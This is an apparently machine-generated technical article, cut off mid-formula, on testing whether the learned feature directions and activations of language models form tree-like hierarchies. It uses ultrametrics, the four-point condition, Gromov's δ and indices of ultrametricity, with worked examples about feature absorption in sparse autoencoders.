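# Testing whether the geometry of learned features is tree-like

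## What it means for feature directions to form a tree

Neural networks represent what they process as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what those numbers stand for, often report that the representations of related concepts form a hierarchy, with general concepts branching into specific ones. Several mathematical tests can help check this claim by measuring how closely a table of distances matches the distances between points on a tree. Most of these tests come from cluster analysis and the reconstruction of evolutionary trees.

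A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the activation. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as that a passage is about science. Interpretability researchers commonly treat a feature as a direction in activation space. A network can represent far more features than its activations have coordinates because the directions can overlap slightly, so researchers cannot read the features off one coordinate at a time.

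A sparse dictionary is a tool for recovering them. It is a large set of directions, learned so that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. The usual way to learn one is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that trains on another network's activations. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, it turns an activation $a$ into feature strengths $f$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat a$:

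$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength with which one feature fires on that token. The reconstruction is a sum of the columns of $W_{dec}$, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a constant. A feature's column is called its decoder direction. Training reduces the reconstruction error, and a sparsity penalty keeps most entries of $f$ at zero.

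*From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They found a feature for science, technology and research, below it a feature for scientific disciplines, and below that a feature for the names of disciplines such as biology or physics. In a simplified version of this tree, science is the parent and biology and physics are its children. If a dictionary has a feature for each of these three concepts, we can measure how far apart their decoder directions are.

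### Nested concepts, nested firing, tree-like distances

Luo and colleagues support the word "hierarchy" with three kinds of evidence, each bearing on a separate claim. A language model judged whether parent and child features made sense as a pair, the researchers counted how often the two fired together, and a two-dimensional plot showed that the activations behind sibling features cluster.

Features can be tree-like in three senses, none of which guarantees another. Their concepts can be nested, as when biology is a science or an owl is a bird. Their firing can be nested, so that the science feature is active whenever the biology feature is. The distances between their vectors can also equal, or nearly equal, path lengths along some tree. The ultrametric inequality, the four-point condition, Gromov's δ and cophenetic correlation use only distances, so they can only provide evidence about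 this third sense.

In the hierarchy Chanin and colleagues define, one feature is the child of another if the parent fires every time the child does. The word "short" starts with S, so a "starts with S" feature ought to fire on it. In one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, they found that it did not. A separate "short" feature fired instead, and its decoder direction included part of the "starts with S" direction. They call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than two.

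Features with unrelated meanings can also pass the usual test for parent and child, which measures the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examined a feature that fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". A feature for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" counted as its child, because the time feature fired weakly on those words and the test counted any activation above zero. The paper also reported a feature with no clear meaning that fired on 20% of tokens and passed as the parent of a great many others.

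Nested firing does not determine the distances between feature directions either. In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues generated data from four features whose directions were orthogonal unit vectors, and made one feature (the child) fire only when another (the parent) did. Any two orthogonal unit vectors are $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ apart, so the child was as far from its parent as from the two unrelated features. The sparsity penalty led the autoencoder they trained on this data to learn a child direction that was the sum of the true parent and child directions. Scaled to unit length, that sum is only about 0.77 from the parent.

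*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar contrast on another toy hierarchy. A standard autoencoder learned similar vectors for parent and child features, while a Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, recovered the true vectors. Distances between decoder directions therefore depend on the training method as well as the network under study.

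A hierarchy of concepts can be hard to see in the distances between their vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses concepts from WordNet, a database that links each English noun to more general nouns. A noun in WordNet can have several parents, so the paper keeps one parent for each noun to get a tree. Words that are fewer links apart appear together in text more often, and for a taxonomy of organisms the paper fits this tendency with the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, where $d$ is the number of links. In the paper's theory, the same curve gives the inner products of the word vectors, which determine the distances between them. Two words one link apart would then be at 84% of the distance between unrelated words, two links apart at 96%, and four links apart at 99.6%. The taxonomy is much clearer in the principal components,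 the directions along which the vectors vary most, where plants separate from animals before birds separate from fish.

Vectors can lie at tree-like distances even when the concepts they represent are not nested. Suppose the features for cold, cool, warm and hot sit at equal steps along a straight line. Their distances exactly match path lengths on a tree without branches, but hot is not a kind of warm. Nava and Wyart also found their coarse-to-fine pattern in word2vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector and has no features that fire. They conclude that such geometry can come from word statistics alone, with no mechanism specific to hierarchy. In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) scored the distances between token activations in ten models. They caution that a more tree-like score does not prove that a model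 stores an explicit symbolic tree.

### Tree metrics, ultrametrics and dendrograms

A distance, or metric, gives every pair of points a number that is zero exactly when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from $x$ to $z$ directly is never longer than going through $y$. A distance is a tree metric if the points can be placed at nodes of a tree with positive edge lengths so that the distance between any two points equals the length of the path between them.

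In a small example tree, the root has two branches, science and sport. Science is 3 below the root and has two leaves, biology and physics, each on an edge of length 1. Sport is 2 below the root and has two leaves, tennis and cricket, each on an edge of length 2. Every leaf is therefore at distance 4 from the root. The middle column of the table gives the distances between leaves, and the last column gives them after the physics edge is lengthened from 1 to 5.

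| Pair | Original tree | Longer physics edge |
|---|---|---|
| biology, physics | 2 | 6 |
| tennis, cricket | 4 | 4 |
| biology, tennis | 8 | 8 |
| biology, cricket | 8 | 8 |
| physics, tennis | 8 | 12 |
| physics, cricket | 8 | 12 |

An ultrametric is a distance that satisfies a stronger version of the triangle inequality, $d(x,z) \le \max\{d(x,y),\,d(y,z)\}$. Equivalently, the two largest distances in every triple of points are equal. The original tree has this property. For example, the distances among biology, physics and tennis are 2, 8 and 8, and those among tennis, cricket and biology are 4, 8 and 8.

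Tree metrics in general satisfy a looser rule, the four-point condition. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways. Each split gives a sum of the two distances within its pairs, and the two largest of the three sums must be equal. Buneman proved that a distance on a finite set is a tree metric exactly when every four points satisfy this condition, a theorem restated in *Ultrametric spaces of branches on arborescent singularities* (2016). For the original tree, the sums are 2 + 4 = 6, 8 + 8 = 16 and 8 + 8 = 16.

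Every ultrametric satisfies the four-point condition and is therefore a tree metric. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) proves this as follows. Label the four points $u, v, w, x$ so that $d(u,v)$ is the smallest of the six distances and $d(u,w) \le d(u,x)$. In an ultrametric, the two longest sides of any triangle are equal, so $d(u,w) = d(v,w)$ and $d(u,x) = d(v,x)$. Two of the three sums in the four-point condition are therefore equal, $d(u,w) + d(v,x) = d(v,w) + d(u,x)$. The third sum, $d(u,v) + d(w,x)$, is no larger, because $d(u,v) \le d(v,w)$ and, by the ultrametric inequality, $d(w,x) \le d(u,x)$.

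A tree metric need not be an ultrametric, as the last column of the table shows. The distances between biology, physics and tennis are now 6, 8 and 12, which violates the ultrametric inequality because 12 is greater than 8. The distances are path lengths on a tree, so they must still be a tree metric, and the three sums of 10, 20 and 20 confirm this. The ultrametric inequality fails because the leaves are no longer equally far from the root. *Tropical Geometry of Phylogenetic Tree Space* (2018) states that the distances between the leaves of a rooted tree are an ultrametric if and only if every leaf is equally far from the root.

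Dictionaries often contain the parent as well as the children, and including the parent can break the ultrametric inequality even when the tree is perfect. In the original tree, for example, the science node lies 1 from biology and 1 from physics, while biology and physics lie 2 apart.

Vectors can follow a hierarchy exactly and still fail both conditions. In Park and colleagues' account, as summarised by Nava and Wyart, a child concept's vector is its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to it. Measurements in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) roughly agree, with an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child and a cosine near zero between the parent and the step from parent to child. For example, animal could be at the origin, bird one unit away, owl one further unit from bird at right angles to the first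 step, and fish one unit from animal in a direction perpendicular to both steps. The three sums of straight-line distances are then 2.00, 2.73 and 2.83. The two largest would be equal in a tree metric, so these distances don't form one, although their squares do.

A dendrogram is the tree that hierarchical clustering produces. *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2010) defines it as a nested family of groupings indexed by height. Every item is alone at height zero, groups only merge as the height grows, and eventually one group remains. In the original tree, biology and physics merge at height 2, tennis and cricket at 4, and everything at 8. The height at which two items first share a group is a distance between them, and Carlsson and Mémoli prove that dendrograms and ultrametrics on a finite set correspond one to one. A dendrogram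 can therefore reproduce the middle column of the table exactly, but not the last column, which is not an ultrametric.

### Why the existence of a tree is no evidence

Agglomerative clustering, the common form of hierarchical clustering, repeatedly merges the two closest groups, records the distance between them as a height, and recomputes the distances from the merged group to the rest, until one group remains. With $n$ items it makes $n-1$ merges, whatever the items are. *Hierarchical Linkage Clustering Beyond Binary Trees and Ultrametrics* (Dreveton, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2025) lists this first among the faults of such methods, which "always return a hierarchy, even if none exists". *Hierarchical Clustering of Asymmetric Networks* (2016) points out that the output can be an ultrametric even when the input is not a proper distance.

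Suppose four features, large red, large blue, small red and small blue, lie at the corners of a square with side 1, so that size varies along one side and colour along the other. Neither property contains the other, but average linkage, which measures the distance between groups as the mean over all pairs, still produces a hierarchy. It might merge the two large items at height 1, then the two small ones at height 1, and join the groups at 1.21, which puts size at the top of the dendrogram and colour underneath. But the first merge is a tie among four equal pairs, and breaking it differently can put colour at the top. Single linkage, which uses the closest pair, merges everything at height 1 and shows no levels. The distances fail the four-point condition, because the two largest of the three sums (2, 2 and 2.83) are unequal, so they fit no tree.

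A dictionary can have the same defect when its training assigns parents. In the hierarchical autoencoder of Luo and colleagues, each finer feature takes the most similar coarser feature as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, so about 80% would get a parent on any data. Cao and colleagues go further and block a child from firing unless its assigned parent fires, so the architecture guarantees nested firing.

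The four-point condition failed on the square, so it can reject some arrangements, but it can also pass too easily. The toy model's four orthogonal vectors are all 1.41 apart, and equal distances satisfy both the ultrametric inequality and the four-point condition exactly. The tree they fit is a star, with every leaf attached directly to the root, and Dreveton and colleagues treat a star as the absence of hierarchy. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions come close to this arrangement by chance, so a good score means little unless we know what score unstructured vectors would get.

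An analyst first chooses which vectors to compare and which distance to use, since either choice can change the result. The analyst then tests triples of vectors against the ultrametric inequality, quadruples against the four-point condition, and a fitted dendrogram against the original distances. Finally, the analyst computes the same scores on data that lacks a hierarchy but resembles the real vectors in other respects, and only then interprets the difference.

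## Which vectors to test and which distance to use

Every test in this field starts from a table of distances, so an analyst first chooses which vectors to compare and which distance to use. Either choice can determine the result. A hierarchy that is clear in a network's average activations can be absent from the directions of a dictionary trained on the same activations. A perfect tree can fail the four-point condition if the analyst uses plain distances where squared ones are needed.

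### Four sets of vectors

Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each token before it takes context into account. If these vectors formed a tree, that would mean the vocabulary is organised by kind, as Nava and Wyart found for the names of plants and animals in word2vec. Each token has only one embedding, so a word with two unrelated meanings can occupy only one place in the tree.

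Hidden states are the activations at later layers, with one vector for each occurrence of a token. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) studied them in BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers plotted the vectors for the word "die" in many sentences and saw separate clusters for three of its meanings. Within one cluster, the occurrences were roughly ordered by how many people had died. They also report that the vectors carry the grammar of the sentence, apparently in a separate subspace. A tree among hidden states could therefore reflect meaning, grammar or something else about the sentences. To test for one of these, an analyst has to hold the others fixed, for instance by placing every word in the same sentence template.

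A class mean is the average of the hidden states of all inputs that share a label. Averaging cancels much of the variation between individual sentences. Coenen and colleagues used class means to identify word meanings, assigning each new occurrence of a word to the meaning with the nearest mean. This method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always guessing the most frequent meaning. If the class means formed a tree, that would show that the network responds to related categories in similar ways, regardless of which features are responsible.

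A tree among a dictionary's decoder directions would show only that the columns of related features overlap.

A small model shows how this differs from a tree among class means. Suppose a network represents science with a vector $p$, and that biology adds a vector $r_1$ and physics adds a vector $r_2$. All three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A passage about biology has the activation $p + r_1$, and a passage about physics has $p + r_2$, so the squared distance between these class means is 2. If sport and tennis follow the same pattern with their own vectors, at right angles to the first three, the squared distance from biology to tennis is 4. The class means therefore form a two-level tree, and we can compute them without a dictionary.

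The mean for the parent class, taken over all science passages (half biology and half physics), is $p + (r_1 + r_2)/2$, which lies midway between the two children instead of at the branching point $p$. Including this mean makes the four-point condition fail even on squared distances. With more children, their additions $r_i$ average out and the mean moves towards $p$.

### What a hierarchy predicts for decoder directions

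A dictionary can divide these activations in several ways. The most natural way uses one column for each of $p$, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a biology passage then activates two features. This dictionary recovers the hierarchy perfectly, but its columns are orthogonal, so they form a star, as the columns of unrelated features would.

In the second division, the columns are $p$, $p + r_1$ and $p + r_2$, and a biology passage activates only one feature. This is feature absorption, as in the "short" example. The two child columns have inner product 1 and each has length $\sqrt 2$, so their cosine is 0.5. After scaling to unit length they are 1.00 apart, while features from different families remain 1.41 apart, so the distances between children now have two levels.

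Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty favours the second division. Let the child's column be $r + t\,p$, where $t$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and let the parent's strength fall to $1 - t$ whenever the child is present. The reconstruction is exact for every $t$. If the child is present with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent is present alone with probability $p_{10}$, the expected sum of the two strengths is

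$$p_{11}(2 - t) + p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as $t$ rises. In this model two siblings have a cosine of $t^2/(1+t^2)$, or 0 at $t = 0$, 0.2 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $t = 1$. The value 0.5 also assumes that the parent's vector and the child's addition are equally long. If the addition has length $\alpha$, full absorption gives $1/(1+\alpha^2)$, so a long addition hides the family resemblance and a short one exaggerates it.

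Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that the child's column can also point partly away from the parent's direction. If a child is present only when its parent is, subtracting any multiple of the parent's direction from the child's column can be offset by raising the parent's strength. This changes neither the reconstruction nor the inputs on which each feature fires. The table gives the distances between unit-length columns for the three cases, with one unit of $p$ subtracted in the last.

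| Columns | Parent to child | Sibling to sibling | Between families |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p,\ r_1,\ r_2$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| $p,\ p+r_1,\ p+r_2$ | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| $p,\ r_1-p,\ r_2-p$ | 1.85 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the siblings cluster together, and their parent is farther from them than any unrelated feature. All three dictionaries reconstruct the same activations from the same hierarchy, so a failed test on decoder directions can't rule out a hierarchy.

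*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes an artificial benchmark, SynthSAEBench-16k, that has the same property by design. It generates activations from 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees in which a child can fire only if its parent does, but every feature's direction is a random unit vector. A dictionary that recovered every direction exactly would therefore have decoder columns whose geometry doesn't reflect the trees. Class means computed from the same data would still reflect them, because every activation in which a child fires also contains its ancestors' directions.

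A dictionary can also drop the children altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this is the cheaper option, using the same model but allowing several siblings to be present at once. With $k$ siblings present, a dictionary with one column per child needs $k$ active features and makes no error. A dictionary with only the parent's column needs one active feature and makes a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active feature costs $\lambda$, the parent alone is cheaper when

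$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 1$ the threshold is 2 with two siblings present and 1.33 with four. With one sibling present at a time, no penalty is high enough. Siblings that exclude each other, such as species in a taxonomy, should therefore keep their own columns, while attributes that often occur together may lose theirs. When Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on data from this model, the switch came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent column alongside columns for the children's additions.

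### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a spelling task where the parent feature is "starts with S" and the children are words or groups of words. They tested hundreds of public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and some of their own for two other small models, and found absorption in every one. The rate rose as dictionaries became wider and sparser. They consider the measured rate an underestimate because their metric counts a case only when the parent does not fire at all and a single other feature clearly takes its place. In their toy models, absorption was often partial. If the parent's strength varied, or if the child sometimes fired without the parent, the parent's feature still fired alongside the child, but more weakly.

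The absorption rate depends heavily on how the dictionary was trained. *SAEBench* (2025), a comparison of autoencoder designs, found the least absorption in Matryoshka autoencoders and the most in the plain ReLU design. For first-letter features in Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka training cut the rate from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Rates from different papers are not always comparable. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench measures how much a feature contributes to a classifier's direction, while the original metric measures how the model's output changes when features are switched off. Chanin's later audit of SAEBench covered six of its metrics but left out the absorption metric, because it diagnoses one specific failure instead of measuring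 general quality.

Peng and colleagues were more optimistic about large dictionaries. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector, and examined features for texts beginning with certain letters. With 2,048 features, the "a" feature fired on only 24% of texts starting with "ab", and the "ab" feature's decoder column contained a substantial share of the "a" direction. With 131,072 features, the "a" feature fired on 95% of those texts. The median cosine among 22 decoder directions for prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072, so the typical pair went from 7% closer than orthogonal vectors to less than 1% closer.

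This appears to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who saw more absorption in wider dictionaries. Differences in sparsity probably explain most of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues allowed 64 active features per text in dictionaries of 32,768 features and 128 in dictionaries of 131,072. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip in the parent's recovery disappeared. That fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more. It also means that the fall in cosine can't be attributed to width alone. Peng and colleagues suggest next testing activations inside language models, which Chanin and colleagues studied.

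Even where absorption is present, it may barely affect the angles. In the "short" example, Chanin and colleagues measured a cosine of only 0.12 between the "short" column and the "starts with S" direction. The "short" feature still supplied the missing information because it fired about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" feature would have. Two children that each had a cosine of 0.12 with their parent, and nothing else in common, would have a cosine of about 0.014 with each other, making them less than 1% closer than unrelated features. An absorption rate of 0.49 describes when features fire, so it doesn't imply sibling cosines near 0.5.

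A test on decoder directions is hard to interpret without knowing the dictionary's width and number of active features, and it is worth repeating on more than one dictionary. Running the same test on class means helps show whether a failure comes from the model's representations or from the dictionary. If the class means form a tree and the decoder directions don't, the dictionary has most likely split the hierarchy into separate parts.

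### Squared or plain distances

The choice between plain and squared distance goes back to work on grammar. A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the words it depends on. In 2019 Hewitt and Manning trained a structural probe, a single linear map applied to BERT's hidden states. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) describes how training adjusts the map so that distances between the mapped words match distances in the parse tree as closely as possible. The match worked when the distances between mapped words were squared, and Hewitt and Manning asked why.

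In Coenen and colleagues' construction, the root of a tree is at the origin and every other node is one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to all the other steps. The route between any two nodes is then a series of perpendicular unit steps, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between them is the number of steps. For trees with weighted edges, *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) uses a step of length $\sqrt w$ for an edge of weight $w$, which makes the squared distance equal to the weighted path length. Random directions also work approximately, because they are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

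If a hierarchy adds an orthogonal vector at each level, squared distances are exact path lengths, so they are the distances to use in the four-point condition. In the earlier example of fish, animal, bird and owl, the sums of squared distances are 2, 4 and 4. Gromov's δ is half the gap between the two largest sums, so it is 0. With plain distances, δ is about 0.05. This small value comes entirely from the choice of distance, but it would be easy to mistake for noise in the data.

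Squaring can also make tree-like data fail the test. If cold, cool, warm and hot lie at unit intervals on a line, their plain distances fit a tree exactly. Their squared distances give sums of 2, 8 and 10, so δ is 1 and the four-point condition fails badly. The squared distances also violate the triangle inequality, because the squared distance from cold to warm is 4 while the two steps through cool add up to 2. The two distances therefore test different hypotheses. Squared distances suit a hierarchy of orthogonal additions, and plain distances suit points along a line or a tree whose branches bend very little. Trying both and reporting the better score gives an analyst two chances to get a passing result, so analysts should choose the distance before testing.

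The ultrametric inequality is less sensitive than the four-point condition to the choice of distance. Applying an increasing function, such as squaring, to every distance keeps equal distances equal and preserves their order, so an exact ultrametric remains one. The four-point condition compares sums of distances, and squaring can make equal sums unequal. Squaring does change the size of an ultrametric violation, which matters when the ultrametric is only approximate. A triple with sides 1, 1.2 and 1.3 has an 8% gap between its two largest sides, and squaring widens the gap to 15%.

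When the vectors are all leaves at the same depth and the steps are orthogonal, their squared distances are an ultrametric. The plain distances are therefore one as well, and both satisfy the four-point condition. *Learning Structured Representations with Hyperbolic Embeddings* (2024) argues that Euclidean distance can't represent even the leaves of a simple label tree. Its example has five classes in two groups, with distances of 2 within a group and 4 between groups. The argument holds in three dimensions, but four are enough to place the five points exactly. Whole trees do pose a problem. When a network in the paper was trained to match a full tree, with averages representing broad classes such as animals and transportation, the distance between those two averages stayed far from its target.

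Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on known parse trees. It can show that a particular tree is recoverable from the hidden states, but the distances it produces are tree-like partly because of that training. Coenen and colleagues had a related problem with a probe for word meanings, which only pushed apart clusters that were already separate until the researchers limited how far it could move them. Tests for tree-likeness should therefore use the original distances, or at least the probe's distances on sentences it has never seen.

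### Length, centring and sign

For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Cosine distance, $1 - \cos\theta$, is half of that, so it gives the same result on the four-point condition. The two distances are no longer proportional when lengths differ, but a decoder column's length has no meaning on its own. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, doubling a column and halving its feature's strength leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and many implementations fix every column at the same length.

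Scaling to unit length is harmless for leaves at equal depth, since they already have the same length, but it matters when parents are in the set. For example, the absorbed columns $p$, $p+r_1$ and $p+r_2$ and an unrelated unit vector $q$ fit a tree at their original lengths, where the three sums of squared distances are all 4. At unit length the sums are 2.59, 2.59 and 3.00, so δ is 0.21 although the hierarchy has not changed. One remedy is to multiply each column by its feature's average strength when it fires, which cancels any arbitrary rescaling. Another is to test the leaves alone.

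Centring, which means subtracting an average vector from every point, doesn't change Euclidean distances because it moves every point by the same amount. It can change cosines a lot. If hidden states share a large common component, all their cosines are close to 1 until the analyst subtracts it. But subtracting the mean of a single family also removes the parent $p$, so the cosine of two siblings $p+r_1$ and $p+r_2$ goes from 0.5 to −1. It is safer to subtract the mean of a broad sample of text than the mean of the vectors under test.

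Zhang and colleagues found that the result can depend heavily on how the direction is computed. In Pythia-160m, another small language model, they computed a direction for each family of WordNet nouns from the activations and measured how much better it matched the parent's decoder direction than the children's. They then checked whether this gap varied across families in the order their theory predicted. At layer 11, when they used the main direction of variation after centring, the rank correlation on unseen families was −0.914, and none of 500 random regroupings of the children did as well. When they used the average direction, the result at the same layer was within the range of the random regroupings.

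The sign of the cosine matters when features point in opposite directions. *AbsTopK* (2025) points out that two common autoencoder designs, TopK and JumpReLU, allow only non-negative feature strengths. A property with two poles may then need two features with nearly opposite columns, which are about 2 apart, while unrelated columns are about 1.41 apart. A triple containing such a pair fails the ultrametric inequality. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would instead make the pair the closest in the set. Signed cosines are the better default for these designs because opposite directions affect the activation differently. Absolute values are appropriate when the sign is arbitrary, as it is for principal components, where Peng and colleagues used them.

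### Choosing the features

Most dictionaries have too many features to test every quadruple, so the analyst works with a subset of features, and some subsets are tree-like for uninteresting reasons.

Near-duplicate columns are the clearest case. If two columns almost coincide, their distances to any third column are almost equal, so every triple containing both nearly satisfies the ultrametric inequality, and every quadruple containing both nearly satisfies the four-point condition. Duplicates are a realistic concern, since *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites high cosines between decoder columns as a sign that standard dictionaries contain many redundant features. Peng and colleagues count two columns from different dictionaries as the same feature when their cosine is at least 0.7, which is sensible for their purpose. Using that threshold to remove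 duplicates within one dictionary would also remove real structure, because a parent and a fully absorbed child have a cosine of 0.71 in the model above. A cut-off above 0.9 is less likely to delete the hierarchy, and results at a second cut-off should be reported for comparison.

Dead features, which never fire, can also inflate the tree-likeness score. Their columns carry no information about the data, but if they are scattered at random they nearly form a star, which is a tree and so scores well. Counting how often each feature fires on a large sample of text is enough to find and remove them.

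Selecting features by their decoder cosines is riskier because it uses the quantity under test. A group chosen for being close together will stand out from other groups, and a few such groups will look like a two-level hierarchy, even though the closeness may have nothing to do with nesting. For example, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows features that cover different parts of one curved surface, such as a temperature scale with features for cold weather and extreme heat at opposite ends.

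Choosing pairs by how their features fire avoids that circularity but introduces another bias. Peng and colleagues used correlations in firing to find 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. But under full absorption, the parent never fires when the child does. A filter that requires nested firing would therefore exclude the pairs whose decoder directions overlap most, and the remaining pairs would look flatter than the whole dictionary.

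The safest way to choose a subset is to start from a list of concepts from outside the network, such as WordNet nouns, geographic names or species, and fix the list before looking at distances. For each concept, the analyst can take the feature whose firing best predicts the label on one half of the data and confirm the match on the other half, as Peng and colleagues did. The report should list concepts without a good match as missing, since the dictionary may have merged them into their parents.

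Zhang and colleagues went further in separating the choice of measurements from the test. They chose their measurements using 50 families, froze the procedure, and applied it to 80 new families that shared no parent concept with the first set. Their filters kept 75 of the new families at layer 6 but only 41 at layer 11, so even a frozen procedure can cover only about half of its sample. They also abandoned the score they had registered in advance, because it depended mainly on how many children a family had. Family size can distort the tree tests in the same way. If one parent has fifty children and the others have three, most triples drawn at random come from within the large family or contain two of its members, so the score mostly describes that family. Drawing the same number of children from each family prevents this.

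## Testing triples of features for the ultrametric inequality

The ultrametric inequality involves three points at a time, so the most direct test is to draw triples from the table of distances and check each one. If we sort the sides of a triangle as $a \ge b \ge c$, the inequality requires $a = b$, so every triangle in an ultrametric is either equilateral or isosceles with a base shorter than its two equal sides. *Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies* (2025) describes the isosceles case as having an angle below 60 degrees between the equal sides. *Hyb-Adam-UM* (2026), a method for reconstructing evolutionary trees from DNA, gives the example of chimpanzees and bonobos, which are close relatives, and humans, who are about equally far from both.

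Decoder directions can form the same kind of triangle. Under full absorption, the unit-length columns for biology and physics are 1.00 apart, and each is 1.41 from the column for tennis. The two longest sides are equal, so the triple satisfies the ultrametric inequality. The triangle's angles are 41, 69 and 69 degrees.

Large red, large blue and small red, from the square of crossed attributes, fail the inequality. Their triangle has sides of 1, 1 and 1.41 and angles of 45, 45 and 90 degrees. It is isosceles too, but its base is the longest side. A parent and two of its absorbed children fail in the same way, because their columns are 0.77, 0.77 and 1.00 apart.

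### Scoring a set of triples

Measured distances are almost never exactly equal, so an analyst needs a score for how closely a set of triples satisfies the inequality. Four kinds of score are common, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same data.

As Murtagh recounts in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008), the physicists Rammal, Toulouse and Virasoro (1986) compared each distance with the subdominant ultrametric, the largest ultrametric that nowhere exceeds the original distances. *On the degree of ultrametricity*, from 1985, had introduced the idea. To find the subdominant distance $u(x,y)$, consider every chain of points leading from $x$ to $y$, note the longest step in each chain, and take the smallest of these longest steps. It is also the height at which single linkage merges the two points. The score is the share of the total distance that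 the ultrametric fails to reproduce:

$$D = \frac{\sum_{x<y}\,[\,d(x,y) - u(x,y)\,]}{\sum_{x<y} d(x,y)}.$$

A perfect ultrametric has $D = 0$. On the square, every subdominant distance is 1, so the two diagonals each shrink by 0.41 and $D$ is 0.12.

This index gives good scores to groups with empty space between them, but a few intermediate points can worsen the score. If two tight groups of features lie 10 apart and another feature sits halfway between them, the longest step in a chain through that feature is 5, so the subdominant distance between the groups is 5 instead of 10. Every pair with one feature in each group then has a discrepancy of half its distance. Murtagh calls this the "friends of friends" or chaining effect.

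Lerman's index, from 1981, uses only the order of the distances. Rank all $N$ pairs from closest to farthest. In an ultrametric, no other pair can rank between the two longest sides of a triangle, apart from ties. Averaging the number of intervening pairs gives a score between 0 and 1,

$$H = \operatorname{mean}\left[\frac{r_a - r_b - 1}{N-3}\right],$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the ranks of the two longest sides and the mean is over all triples. The choice between plain and squared distance therefore has no effect on $H$.

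Murtagh used this index extensively but concluded that ranks are a poor basis for judging real-valued distances among many points. Ranks magnify tiny differences. Suppose most pairs in the table are unrelated features whose distances differ only by independent noise. These distances are nearly tied, but their ranks fill a large block. In a triangle of two siblings and a feature unrelated to them, both long sides fall in this block, and their ranks differ on average by a third of its length. In a triangle of three unrelated features, the ranks of the two longest sides differ on average by only about a quarter of its length. A true tree with a little noise can therefore get a worse $H$ than data with no tree structure.

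Murtagh's own index, which Murtagh (2004), in *Quantifying ultrametricity*, presented as an alternative to the earlier ones, counts triangles that nearly pass. Given three points, the analyst computes the angles of the triangle, sets aside the smallest, and checks whether the other two differ by at most 2 degrees. The angle facing a side of length $x$ comes from the cosine formula, which Bradley (2024), in *On the Local Ultrametricity of Finite Metric Data*, includes in a step-by-step account of the method:

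$$\cos\theta_x = \frac{y^2 + z^2 - x^2}{2yz}.$$

The index $\alpha$ is the share of non-degenerate triangles that pass. Its best score is 1, whereas the best score for $D$ and $H$ is 0. The triple of absorbed siblings and the outsider passes. Every triple from the square fails, so the square has $\alpha = 0$.

The 2-degree tolerance is stricter for narrow triangles. It lets the two longest sides of a nearly equilateral triangle differ by about 2%, but by only about 0.25% if the base is a seventh as long as the other sides. Narrow triangles come from tight groups that are far apart, so at the same level of noise, $\alpha$ is harsher on data with pronounced levels than on data with none.

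A fourth approach averages the size of the violations instead of counting passes. Zubarev (2013), in *On stochastic generation of ultrametrics in high-dimensional Euclidean spaces*, uses

$$U = \operatorname{mean}\left[1 - \frac{b}{a}\right], \qquad E = \operatorname{mean}\left[1 - \frac{c}{a}\right],$$

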